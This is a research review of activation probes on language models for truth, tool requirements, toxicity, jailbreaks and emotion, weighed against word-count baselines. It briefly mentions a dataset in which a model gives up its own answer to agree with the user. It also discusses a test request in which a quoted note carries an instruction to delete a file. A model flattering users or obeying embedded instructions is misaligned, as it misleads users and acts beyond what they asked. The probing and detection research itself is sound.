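This also affects the paper's main claim, that models "know" about an error without saying so. The probes predicted whether an error would spoil the final answer no better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The model may have detected the error and failed to use that information, but a probe that responded only to unusual numbers would give the same result even if the model had detected no error.

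### Fixed answer templates on unseen questions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on new wording. Their probes predict whether an answer is correct from the activations at the answer's last token. The main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. With whole questions held out, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B.

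For the test of wording, they used Qwen2-7B and five versions of every answer. One was the original, and the others put a phrase in front of it: "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put,". They trained the probe on original answers and tested it on reworded answers to other questions. The AUROC was 0.998 on the training data and 0.926 on the test data. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.072 to features specific to the paraphrases, but three things changed between the two scores:

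- The test answers played no part in fitting the probe. Each vector has 3,584 numbers and there were only about 1,300 training answers, so a linear probe could probably have fitted random labels too. A training score of 0.998 is therefore not informative.
- The test questions were new.
- The wording was new.

Testing the same probe on the original answers to the held-out questions would isolate the effect of wording. Cho and colleagues do not report this, but other experiments in the paper give scores for the same model on unseen questions in their original wording. These vary with the set-up. Using three of them as substitutes for the missing score splits the drop as follows:

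| Score on original wording, unseen questions | Drop from fitting and new questions | Drop from new wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| 0.916 | 0.082 | −0.010 |
| 0.885 | 0.113 | −0.041 |

New wording therefore seems to have caused almost none of the drop. Most or all of it comes from the probe having been fitted to its training answers and from the questions being new. Separating those two causes would require testing the probe on reworded answers to the training questions. If it did much better on these than on new questions, it would be relying partly on answers it had already fitted.

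The small effect of wording is less impressive than it sounds, because the templates hardly change the answers. Every word of the original remains in the same order, and so does the last token, where the probe reads the activations. Suppose that a prefix adds the same vector s to the activations of every answer. The probe's score becomes

w · (x + s) + b = (w · x + b) + w · s

Every score moves by the same amount, w · s, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Real prefixes will not shift all answers equally, but correct and incorrect answers get the same prefixes, so the prefix alone can't reveal the label.

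A free paraphrase changes a statement much more than a short introduction does, because it alters the vocabulary, the word order and sometimes the last token. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could become "Australia's seat of government is in Sydney" or "Sydney is where Australia has its capital". Cho and colleagues showed that the probe still works when a short introduction precedes the statement, but they did not show that it works when the statement is paraphrased.

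The study also lacked a word-count baseline. A probe given only the length of the answer reached 0.54, so length does not explain the results, but vocabulary might. For instance, correct answers may often contain a denial, which a word-count classifier could detect. The missing baseline matters more because GPT-2 scored 0.80, and such a small model is unlikely to encode the truth about many of the misconceptions.

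In another of their experiments, on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, the detector's AUROC fell much further, from 0.957 when the answers came from the dataset to 0.688 when the model had chosen them itself. One possible reason is that the detector partly measures whether an answer is the one the model would choose. That would help to separate right from wrong answers in the dataset, but not among the model's own choices.

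### When rewording lowers the score

In Zolfaghari's study of honest and dishonest fine-tuning, grouping by question also made little difference, but the probes' AUROC fell from almost 1 to near chance when Zolfaghari tested them on paraphrases of the same questions. Grouping by question could not have predicted this drop, because it tests probes on new questions in the same style rather than on rewordings of the same question.

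This case is unusual because the labels identified which version of the model had produced the activations. The result is also hard to reconcile with another of Zolfaghari's tests, in which probes trained on TruthfulQA worked almost as well on MMLU exam questions for four of the five models, even though those questions were also worded differently. Some other feature of the paraphrase test, such as the format of the texts, may therefore have contributed to the fall.

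Even an unconfounded drop in probe accuracy on reworded statements has two possible explanations. The probe may have learned the wording of its training texts, while the model represents truth similarly across phrasings. Or the model's representation of truth may depend on wording, in which case even an ideal probe would do worse. Testing the already trained probe on new wording cannot distinguish between these explanations.

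### Training new probes on altered text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, addressed this problem by training and testing their probes on the altered text. Each probe could then find the direction that best separated true from false statements in that wording. They argued that if a probe still did badly, the cause was the model's representation. The researchers, from Meta and the University of Zurich, tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

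They used four datasets: simple true or false statements, TruthfulQA, and exam-style questions from OpenBookQA and MMLU. They added one to five typing errors, inserted stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). For each version they calculated the AUROC and the average perplexity, then fitted a line relating the two. A negative slope means that true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less probable under the model.

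On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, and the score fell as perplexity rose. These are the slopes for linear probes on six of the ten models:

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.77 | −1.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
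| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The direction of these slopes is more informative than their size. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but if both variables had been standardised in the usual way, no slope could be below −1. The slopes also depend on how much perplexity varies. If the AUROC falls by 0.10 while perplexity rises by 20, the slope is −0.005, but if perplexity rises by only 5, the same fall gives −0.02. Altered text may raise perplexity less in a large model, so the steep slopes for the 70-billion-parameter model do not necessarily mean that its AUROC fell further.

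The zeros for Gemma probably don't indicate stability. Their standard errors are also 0.00, as expected if the probes had learned nothing and scored about 0.5 on every version. Haller and colleagues similarly left the smallest Llama model out of their size comparison because its AUROC was only 0.59 before any alteration. Gemma's nonlinear probes had some negative slopes, but most were small compared with their standard errors.

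### Why a new probe can also fail

The results show that altered wording makes truth harder for many probes to detect, but they don't establish the cause as firmly as Haller and colleagues suggest. The researchers chose the best of six layers on the original text and used it for all the altered versions. If a model needs more layers to interpret a misspelt or rearranged sentence, truth might be detectable at a later layer. Searching all the layers again for each alteration would test this.

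Some alterations may also make the original label wrong, for example by changing one letter to turn "Iran" into "Iraq". Typing errors also split familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, so even a probe that relied on vocabulary would do worse. Without a layer-0 or word-count baseline on the altered texts, the decline could come from the model's representation of truth or just from the words that happened to predict it. Haller and colleagues also drew their folds at random, so the opposite-label leakage described earlier could have exaggerated the decline if the data contained closely related true and false statements.

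The models' own answers offer a partial check. Haller and colleagues showed each model six examples, asked whether a statement was correct, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers. On Llama-3.1-8B and simple statements, this method had a slope of −0.64, steeper than the linear probe's, which supports the view that the altered wording affected the model itself. On the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the slope was shallower for the model's answers (−0.37) than for the linear probe (−0.98), as it was on MMLU (−0.92 and −3.35). The largest model therefore seems to have kept information that the probes missed. But its prompts asked it to judge correctness, while the probes used activations from the statements alone.

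Haller and colleagues point out that most of their alterations are unlike natural paraphrase, which is difficult to produce automatically without changing the meaning. Translation, which comes closest to ordinary language, barely raised perplexity but lowered the AUROC considerably, so wording can matter even when the text remains about as predictable to the model.

### Negation at different depths

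For negation, the evidence does separate the two explanations. Earlier researchers found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the negated statements, and these did as well as probes for the affirmative statements. The information was therefore present in the model's representations, and the earlier failures came from the probes.

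Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this failure depends on the layer. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on other sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, which means the probes almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes ranked the negated sentences correctly.

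Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had suggested how this could happen. A model may represent both whether a statement is true and whether its words are closely associated, as "Paris" and "France" are. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and suppose that the probe's score is

a × truth + b × association

In affirmative statements about cities, truth and association agree, so the score is (a + b)t. In negated statements they disagree, because "Paris is not in France" is false but "Paris" and "France" are associated. The score is then (a − b)t, and if b is larger than a, the probe ranks the false statements above the true ones. Training on both kinds of statement removes the advantage of using association.

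The results of Poulis and colleagues fit this account if association dominates the early layers and truth becomes more prominent in later ones. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, and one that does not reverse explained about 0.10. At layer 12 both explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers the direction that does not reverse became the stronger one. Both explanations therefore hold, since the early representation depends on wording and a probe trained only on affirmative statements also relies on the wrong one of the available features.

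### Training on several datasets

Researchers tested truth probes on unfamiliar kinds of text before grouped splits by phrasing became a concern. Marks and Tegmark wrote several datasets, each with a fixed template and topic, then trained probes on one and tested them on the others, which held out both phrasing and subject. On LLaMA-2 13B and 70B, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The comparisons and the Spanish statements share so little vocabulary that a simple lexical confound is unlikely to explain this accuracy.

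They also checked whether the probes were detecting likely text instead of truth by training other probes on nonfactual passages that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These other probes did well on some datasets in which true statements were also more likely, but worse than chance on some in which true statements were less likely, so likelihood could not explain the success of the truth probes.

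Cho and colleagues obtained a less favourable result with probes trained only on TruthfulQA, which had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question-answering datasets, depending on the model. When they trained on several datasets and tested on one left out, the average rose from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B, but only from 0.500 to 0.503 for GPT-2. The models' activations did not change, so for the larger models much of the failure must have come from the narrow training data.

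On HaluEval, another dataset, the TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.98 to 0.99. Cho and colleagues conclude that a correctness signal was present but pointed in another direction. This is doubtful because GPT-2 also scored 0.98 on HaluEval, but only 0.58 on the science questions in SciQ. A difference in style between HaluEval's right and wrong answers would explain GPT-2's scores better than knowledge of the facts. Success after retraining is evidence of a correctness signal only if the new dataset has no such confound.

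Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a probe's failure to transfer does not show that a shared direction is absent. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical or fictional, worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on examples in which the model gave up its own answer to agree with the user. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them.

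Joint training does not by itself prove that the datasets share one representation. Suppose direction u separates true from false statements in dataset A but has no effect in B, and direction v separates them in B but has no effect in A. A probe with weights u + v works on both datasets, even though they share no truth direction. Ying and colleagues extracted several mutually perpendicular directions that each worked on all the datasets, but they trained each direction on all the datasets, so the same objection applies. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on a dataset left out of training.

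### Comparing probes trained on one phrasing and on many

The same approach would work for phrasings. A researcher could write each statement in 20 free paraphrases, hold out five of the paraphrases and some of the statements, and train three probes on equal numbers of examples: one on a single phrasing, one on the other 15, and one on the five held-out phrasings. The researcher would then test all three on the held-out statements in the held-out phrasings. The table gives illustrative AUROCs for some possible results.

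| Trained on one phrasing | Trained on 15 other phrasings | Trained on the held-out phrasings | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | The narrow probe was at fault. A direction that works across wordings exists. |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Truth is readable in each wording, but probably along different directions. |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Truth is hard to read linearly from these phrasings at this layer. The model's representation may depend on wording. |
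| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Both explanations may contribute, or 15 phrasings may be too few. |

All three rows would need a word-count baseline and a layer-0 probe for comparison. The third would also need tests at other layers and with more training data before attributing a poor result to the model. If the model still judged the reworded statements correctly when asked, the information would have to be somewhere in its computation, even though the linear probe did not detect it.

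## Tool-requirement probes tested on misleading wording

Held-out phrasings can still share words with the training set that give away the label, so a stricter test uses requests whose words suggest the wrong label. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on probes that predict, before a model has written anything, what a user's request will require of it.

Each request has three labels with two possible values:

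| Label | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Available: the request contains the information, or it is a stable fact | External: the model has to look something up |
| Transformation | Retrieve: the model passes the information on as it is | Transform: the model has to calculate, count or compare |
| World Effect | Observe: the user only wants to know something | Mutate: the user wants something sent, booked, deleted or changed |

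Together the labels define eight classes. For example, a prompt asking which element has the symbol Fe is labeled available, retrieve and observe. A prompt asking the model to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest one first is labeled external, transform and mutate.

Choo and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a separate logistic regression for each label on the vector of the last prompt token and chose the layers on a validation set of 160 requests. Their main measure is joint accuracy, the share of requests for which all three labels are predicted correctly. Random guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

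### Scenario families and held-out domains

Half of the 1,600 training requests came mainly from existing benchmarks. GPT-5-mini wrote the other half in scenario families, which are sets of eight requests about one situation, one for each class. In a library family that served as an example for the others, one request is for the closing time given on a notice, and another is to reserve the free study room closest to noon.

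Every family contains all eight classes, so the topic of a request does not reveal its label. Choo and colleagues also kept each family on one side of the train-test split. Otherwise, details of a situation learned in training could have misled a probe on the remaining requests in that family, as country names misled Marks's probes.

The 210 families cover 25 domains, such as banking and smart homes. Twenty domains each supplied five families for training, one for validation and two for testing. The other five domains, including healthcare appointments and government services, each supplied ten families for testing only. The main test set has 920 requests, including 200 based on other benchmarks.

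The paper does not give separate scores for the five held-out domains, but the overall score sets a lower limit. The least accurate probes got 69 of the 920 requests wrong. Even if all 69 were among the 400 requests from held-out domains, joint accuracy there would still be 331/400, or 83 per cent. However, at least one held-out domain, airline customer support, overlaps with a training domain, flights.

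Holding out families tests the probe on new situations, but not necessarily on new ways of asking. In the benchmark half of the training data, all the trivia questions are in one class and all the school maths problems are in another. The held-out benchmarks follow the same pattern, with different trivia and harder maths, so a probe could still succeed by recognising the type of question.

The scenario families may contain a similar cue. A program rotated the kinds of processing among the classes to add variety. The published rotation seems to assign arithmetic, counts, totals and date calculations only to requests with available information, and comparisons, unit conversions, thresholds and rankings only to requests that need outside information. A phrase such as "which is higher" would then be a cue for "external" in every domain, including the held-out ones.

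### Text classifiers on the main test

Choo and colleagues trained three text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests. The first used TF-IDF weights for words and word pairs, and the second added sequences of three to five characters.

The third was a logistic regression on sentence embeddings from E5, a separate and much smaller language model. Unlike word counts, sentence embeddings can be similar for two requests that use different words for the same thing, and they can change with word order.

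The table shows joint accuracy in per cent on the main test and on 220 requests with misleading wording.

| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 | 33.6 |
| Probe, Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Probe, Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 60.9 | 33.9 |
| Probe, Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 58.2 | 34.3 |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 | 44.6 |
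| Words and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 | 50.1 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 | 46.9 |

On the main test, the probes beat the best text classifier by only 6.5 to 8.8 points. Words and word pairs could account for about 71 of the 82 points by which the Llama probe exceeds chance. Much of the task also seems easy, because the Llama probes were already 87 to 93 per cent accurate on each label in the validation set after a single layer.

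The text classifiers also weaken the claim in the paper's title. When Choo and colleagues asked the models to label the requests, joint accuracy was only 54 to 69 per cent, and they concluded that the models contain information that they do not reliably express. But the word-count classifier beat every model's answers by at least 14 points without access to the models' activations. Part of the gap probably comes from training. The labelling rules are rather particular, in that booking the first available slot requires no processing but booking the one closest to noon does. The classifiers had 1,600 labelled examples of these rules, while the models had only the definitions and four examples.

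### Requests whose words suggest the wrong label

GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests, each of which targets one label. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled them without seeing the intended answers, and Choo and colleagues kept 220 that passed this and other checks. They did not use probe or text classifier results to choose the requests.

In one request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The answer is in the request, so the correct labels are "available", "retrieve" and "observe", even though the title suggests that the model has to check a live inventory.

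Suppose that a word-count classifier for Source has learned these weights, where positive values mean "external":

| "current" | "stock" | "report" | "lists" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 | +1.5 |

The classifier wrongly labels the request "external". If the request had not mentioned the number 44, the model would have had to open the report and "external" would have been right, but the sum of the word weights would hardly have changed. The correct label depends on whether the request contains the number the user asks for, which a sum of single-word weights does not capture.

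The next table shows how often the Llama probe and the text classifiers got the targeted label right. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Targeted label | Requests | Probe, main test | Probe, misleading wording | Best text classifier, misleading wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 77 | 97.3 | 72.7 | 64.9 |
| Transformation | 70 | 97.3 | 67.1 | 55.7 |
| World Effect | 73 | 99.2 | 97.3 | 79.5 |

The test set is less misleading than its design suggests. A classifier that always followed the misleading words would score zero, but the best text classifiers scored 56 to 80 per cent, so other words in the requests often outweighed the misleading ones. No text classifier fell below chance except on Transformation, where the two that used words directly scored 44 per cent.

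The probe's lead is clear only on World Effect, where it got 71 of the 73 requests right and the best text classifier got 58. On Source, the scores were 56 and 50 out of 77, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The probe's lead on Transformation, 47 to 39 out of 70, is also uncertain.

The result on World Effect is surprising at first, because this label depends on the verb in the request. "Find a hotel" counts as observing even if the user obviously wants to book one. The difficult part is telling a verb that the user wants carried out from one that is merely quoted. In one example that GPT-5 received as guidance, a note contains an instruction to delete a file, but the user asks only to see the file's path. Word counts include "delete" whether it is requested or quoted, while the probe rarely made a mistake on requests that targeted World Effect.

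### Why the probes also lost 30 points

The probes probably rely in part on the same cues as the text classifiers. When the wording was misleading, the Llama probe's error rate on the targeted label rose from 3 per cent to 27 per cent for Source and 33 per cent for Transformation. If "current" usually accompanies "external" in the training data, a probe can reduce its training error by using the word as a cue. The probe's joint accuracy of 94 per cent on the main test is therefore a poor guide to its performance on requests with unusual wording.

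The misleading words may not explain the whole drop. The Llama probe got the targeted label right for 174 of the 220 requests, but all three labels right for only 133. In the 41 cases that make up the difference, almost half of its 87 failures, the probe failed on a label that the request was not designed to disguise. At the error rates of the main test, we would expect at most about ten such cases.

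Some of the misleading words may have affected more than one label. The question about the cables contains "how many", which often signals counting and so suggests "transform". GPT-5 may also have written in a different style from the training data. If the rotation of processing types created a cue for Source, the new requests may have lacked it.

Choo and colleagues created a control for each request, but the control also changed the correct answer for the targeted label. They acknowledge that differences between the two versions could therefore not be attributed to misleading wording alone, and they left the controls out of the comparison. A better control would keep all three labels the same and remove only the cue, for example by renaming the report "Cable List". If the probe was right about "Cable List" and wrong about "Current Stock", the title would be the cause of the error.

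If a new probe trained on some of the misleading requests did well on others, the model's activations would contain the right answer and the original probe would have learned the wrong direction. Haller and colleagues used this method for truth. With only 220 requests, it would need careful control of overfitting.

### Word counts on high-stakes conversations, toxicity and emotions

The Llama probe beat the best text classifier by 8 points on the main test and by 22 on the misleading requests. The margin therefore depends on the test set as well as the probe, and studies of other concepts show that it can vary widely.

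*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* studied conversations in which a model's reply could have serious real-world consequences. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for examples, it relied heavily on particular words. They then had it write pairs of situations, generate similar messages for both, and vary the tone, length and language. They also removed texts dominated by giveaway words. A bag-of-words classifier was 88.9 per cent accurate on the training data, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes.

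Some of these words help little outside the synthetic data. The six test datasets include medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and conversations in which a model uses tools. The probe's average AUROC on these datasets was 0.916, much higher than the best word-based classifier's. The probe was slightly more flexible than a standard linear probe because it also learned how much weight to give each token. The comparison may also favour the probe a little, since removing texts with giveaway words left the word classifier with less to learn from.

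For toxicity, word counts come much closer to matching the probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* compared the two on an ordinary test set and on one where the two classes had more similar vocabulary. The table gives the AUROC. The researchers trained the probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and transferred them to a 3-billion-parameter one without labels from the smaller model.

| Concept | Word counts, ordinary test | Probe, ordinary test | Word counts, matched vocabulary | Probe, matched vocabulary |
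|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.828 | 0.778 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.969 |

The probe's lead over word counts on toxicity grew from 0.05 to 0.15 when the vocabulary was more similar. On jailbreaks, word counts did better on both tests. Transferring the probe between models lowered its jailbreak score, but its AUROC was only 0.974 even on the model it was trained on. The researchers also tried excluding every text that contained any of the 50 most predictive words, but this removed all the jailbreaks.

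Matching made vocabulary less informative, but word counts still reached 0.71 to 0.83 on the matched test. The paper is therefore wrong to describe the test as eliminating lexical shortcuts entirely.

Even for a single dataset, an average margin can hide large differences. In *From Encoding to Generation*, where the probe beat TF-IDF by 9 points on ten emotions, the researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish two emotions at a time, with these accuracies in per cent:

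| Pair | Probe | TF-IDF | Share of TF-IDF's errors that the probe avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid and terrified | 60.3 | 61.4 | none |
| Devastated and sad | 75.5 | 66.7 | about a quarter |
| Lonely and furious | 98.8 | 92.7 | more than four fifths |
| Furious and grateful | 98.0 | 87.5 | more than four fifths |

The last column compares the error rates. For "lonely" and "furious", the error rate falls from 7.3 to 1.2 per cent, although the gain is only 6.1 points. For "devastated" and "sad", a larger gain of almost 9 points removes a much smaller share of the errors. A gain in points therefore looks small whenever the baseline is close to 100 per cent.

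"Afraid" and "terrified" are hard for both classifiers, probably because people use the two labels for similar situations. The probe's failure to beat TF-IDF on this pair is little evidence about how the model represents fear.

### When word counts match the probe

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* requires a probe to beat the text baselines. That is a reasonable requirement for claiming that the model represents something beyond the wording, but a probe that fails it does not show that the model lacks the concept.

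Some concepts are closely tied to particular words. Suppose every toxic message in a dataset contains a slur and no other message does. A list of slurs then scores 100 per cent, so no probe could beat it, even on a model that represents toxicity perfectly. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found a milder case when it probed for the operations that models carry out in their written reasoning. The probes beat the best text classifier overall in all three models, but fell slightly behind it on decomposition, or breaking a problem into parts, because models usually do this with stock phrases.

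Two equally accurate classifiers may be right about different texts. If each is 80 per cent accurate, they may fail on the same fifth of the texts or on two separate fifths. Researchers can check this by testing whether the probe's score helps predict the label once the word-based classifier's score is known.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) did this for the strength of the evidence behind medical claims. TF-IDF scored 78.9, higher than the classifiers trained on activations. Adding the activations to the word features did not improve on TF-IDF for any of the 22 models, and lowered the score by 5.6 points on average. The combined classifier could in principle have ignored the activations, so the drop suggests that it had too many features to fit well. The drop alone is therefore not strong evidence against the activations.

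A second test used a partial correlation, which measures how closely the activation-based score follows the true grade after the word-based score has been taken into account. If p is the activation-based score, w the word-based score and y the grade, it is

(r_py − r_pw × r_wy) / √[(1 − r_pw²)(1 − r_wy²)]

where each r is the correlation between the two quantities named. Suppose that the activation-based score has a correlation of 0.5 with the grade and 0.7 with the word-based score, and that the word-based score has a correlation of 0.6 with the grade. The result is

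(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.14

The overlap between the two scores accounts for most of the original correlation of 0.5. The remaining rank correlation was 0.114 and was not statistically significant in any of the study's 22 models. The activations therefore seem to have added very little that these linear methods could extract.

The classifiers trained on activations beat a weaker baseline, which used only the claim's length, density of hedging words and token frequency, by 11.3 points. Using that baseline alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

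### When the probe beats word counts

A probe can beat word counts without detecting an abstract concept, because activations also contain information about synonyms and word order. Consider two requests:

- Show me the note "Delete the file".
- Delete the file "Show me the note".

The two requests contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that counts single words has to give them the same label, even though the first is only to see a note and the second is to delete something. A rule based only on the first verb gets both right without representing what it means to change something, so a probe could beat word counts by detecting that verb.

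The misleading requests partly guard against a rule based on the first verb. Some requests that target World Effect first ask the model to look something up and then to send or save the result, so the first verb would wrongly suggest "observe". The probe's 97 per cent on this label is therefore hard to explain by the first verb alone, although a more complicated rule about word order could still explain it.

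*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, accepts these limits of TF-IDF because each word has a single weight that researchers can inspect. It lists word vectors and pretrained language models among the alternatives. Stronger baselines rule out more of the simple explanations for a probe's success:

| Text baseline | What it can detect beyond single words | What it can miss |
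|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and character sequences | Short phrases, word endings | Synonyms, order over longer distances |
| Layer-0 probe, averaged over all tokens | Words with similar embeddings | Word order |
| Sentence embeddings | Synonyms and some word order | Distinctions that the embedding model does not preserve |
| Language model fine-tuned on the text | Most patterns in the text | Patterns that its training data do not teach it |

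Running several of these baselines is worthwhile because the strongest one is not always obvious in advance. For Tsatsos, it was character sequences. On the emotion data, the layer-0 probe did no better than TF-IDF, so similar embeddings do not seem to explain the best layer's 9-point lead, though word order still could.

Choo and colleagues found that sentence embeddings did no better than word counts on the misleading requests, so synonyms alone probably do not explain the probes' lead there either. But embedding models such as E5 mainly learn to place texts with related content close together, so "Show me my balance" and "Email my balance to Alice" may get similar vectors even though their World Effect labels differ. Fine-tuning E5 on the 1,600 training requests would have been a tougher test. On harmful requests, by contrast, Mishra and colleagues found that a classifier on sentence embeddings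 did about as well as ordinary linear probes.

Stronger baselines are limited in what they can show, because a model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle match any probe. In the high-stakes study, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to classify the conversations, and it did better than the probe on its own activations. This does not suggest that the probe had learned only wording, because a large language model may well represent how serious a situation is. Wording would be a simple explanation for the probe's score if a word count had done better.
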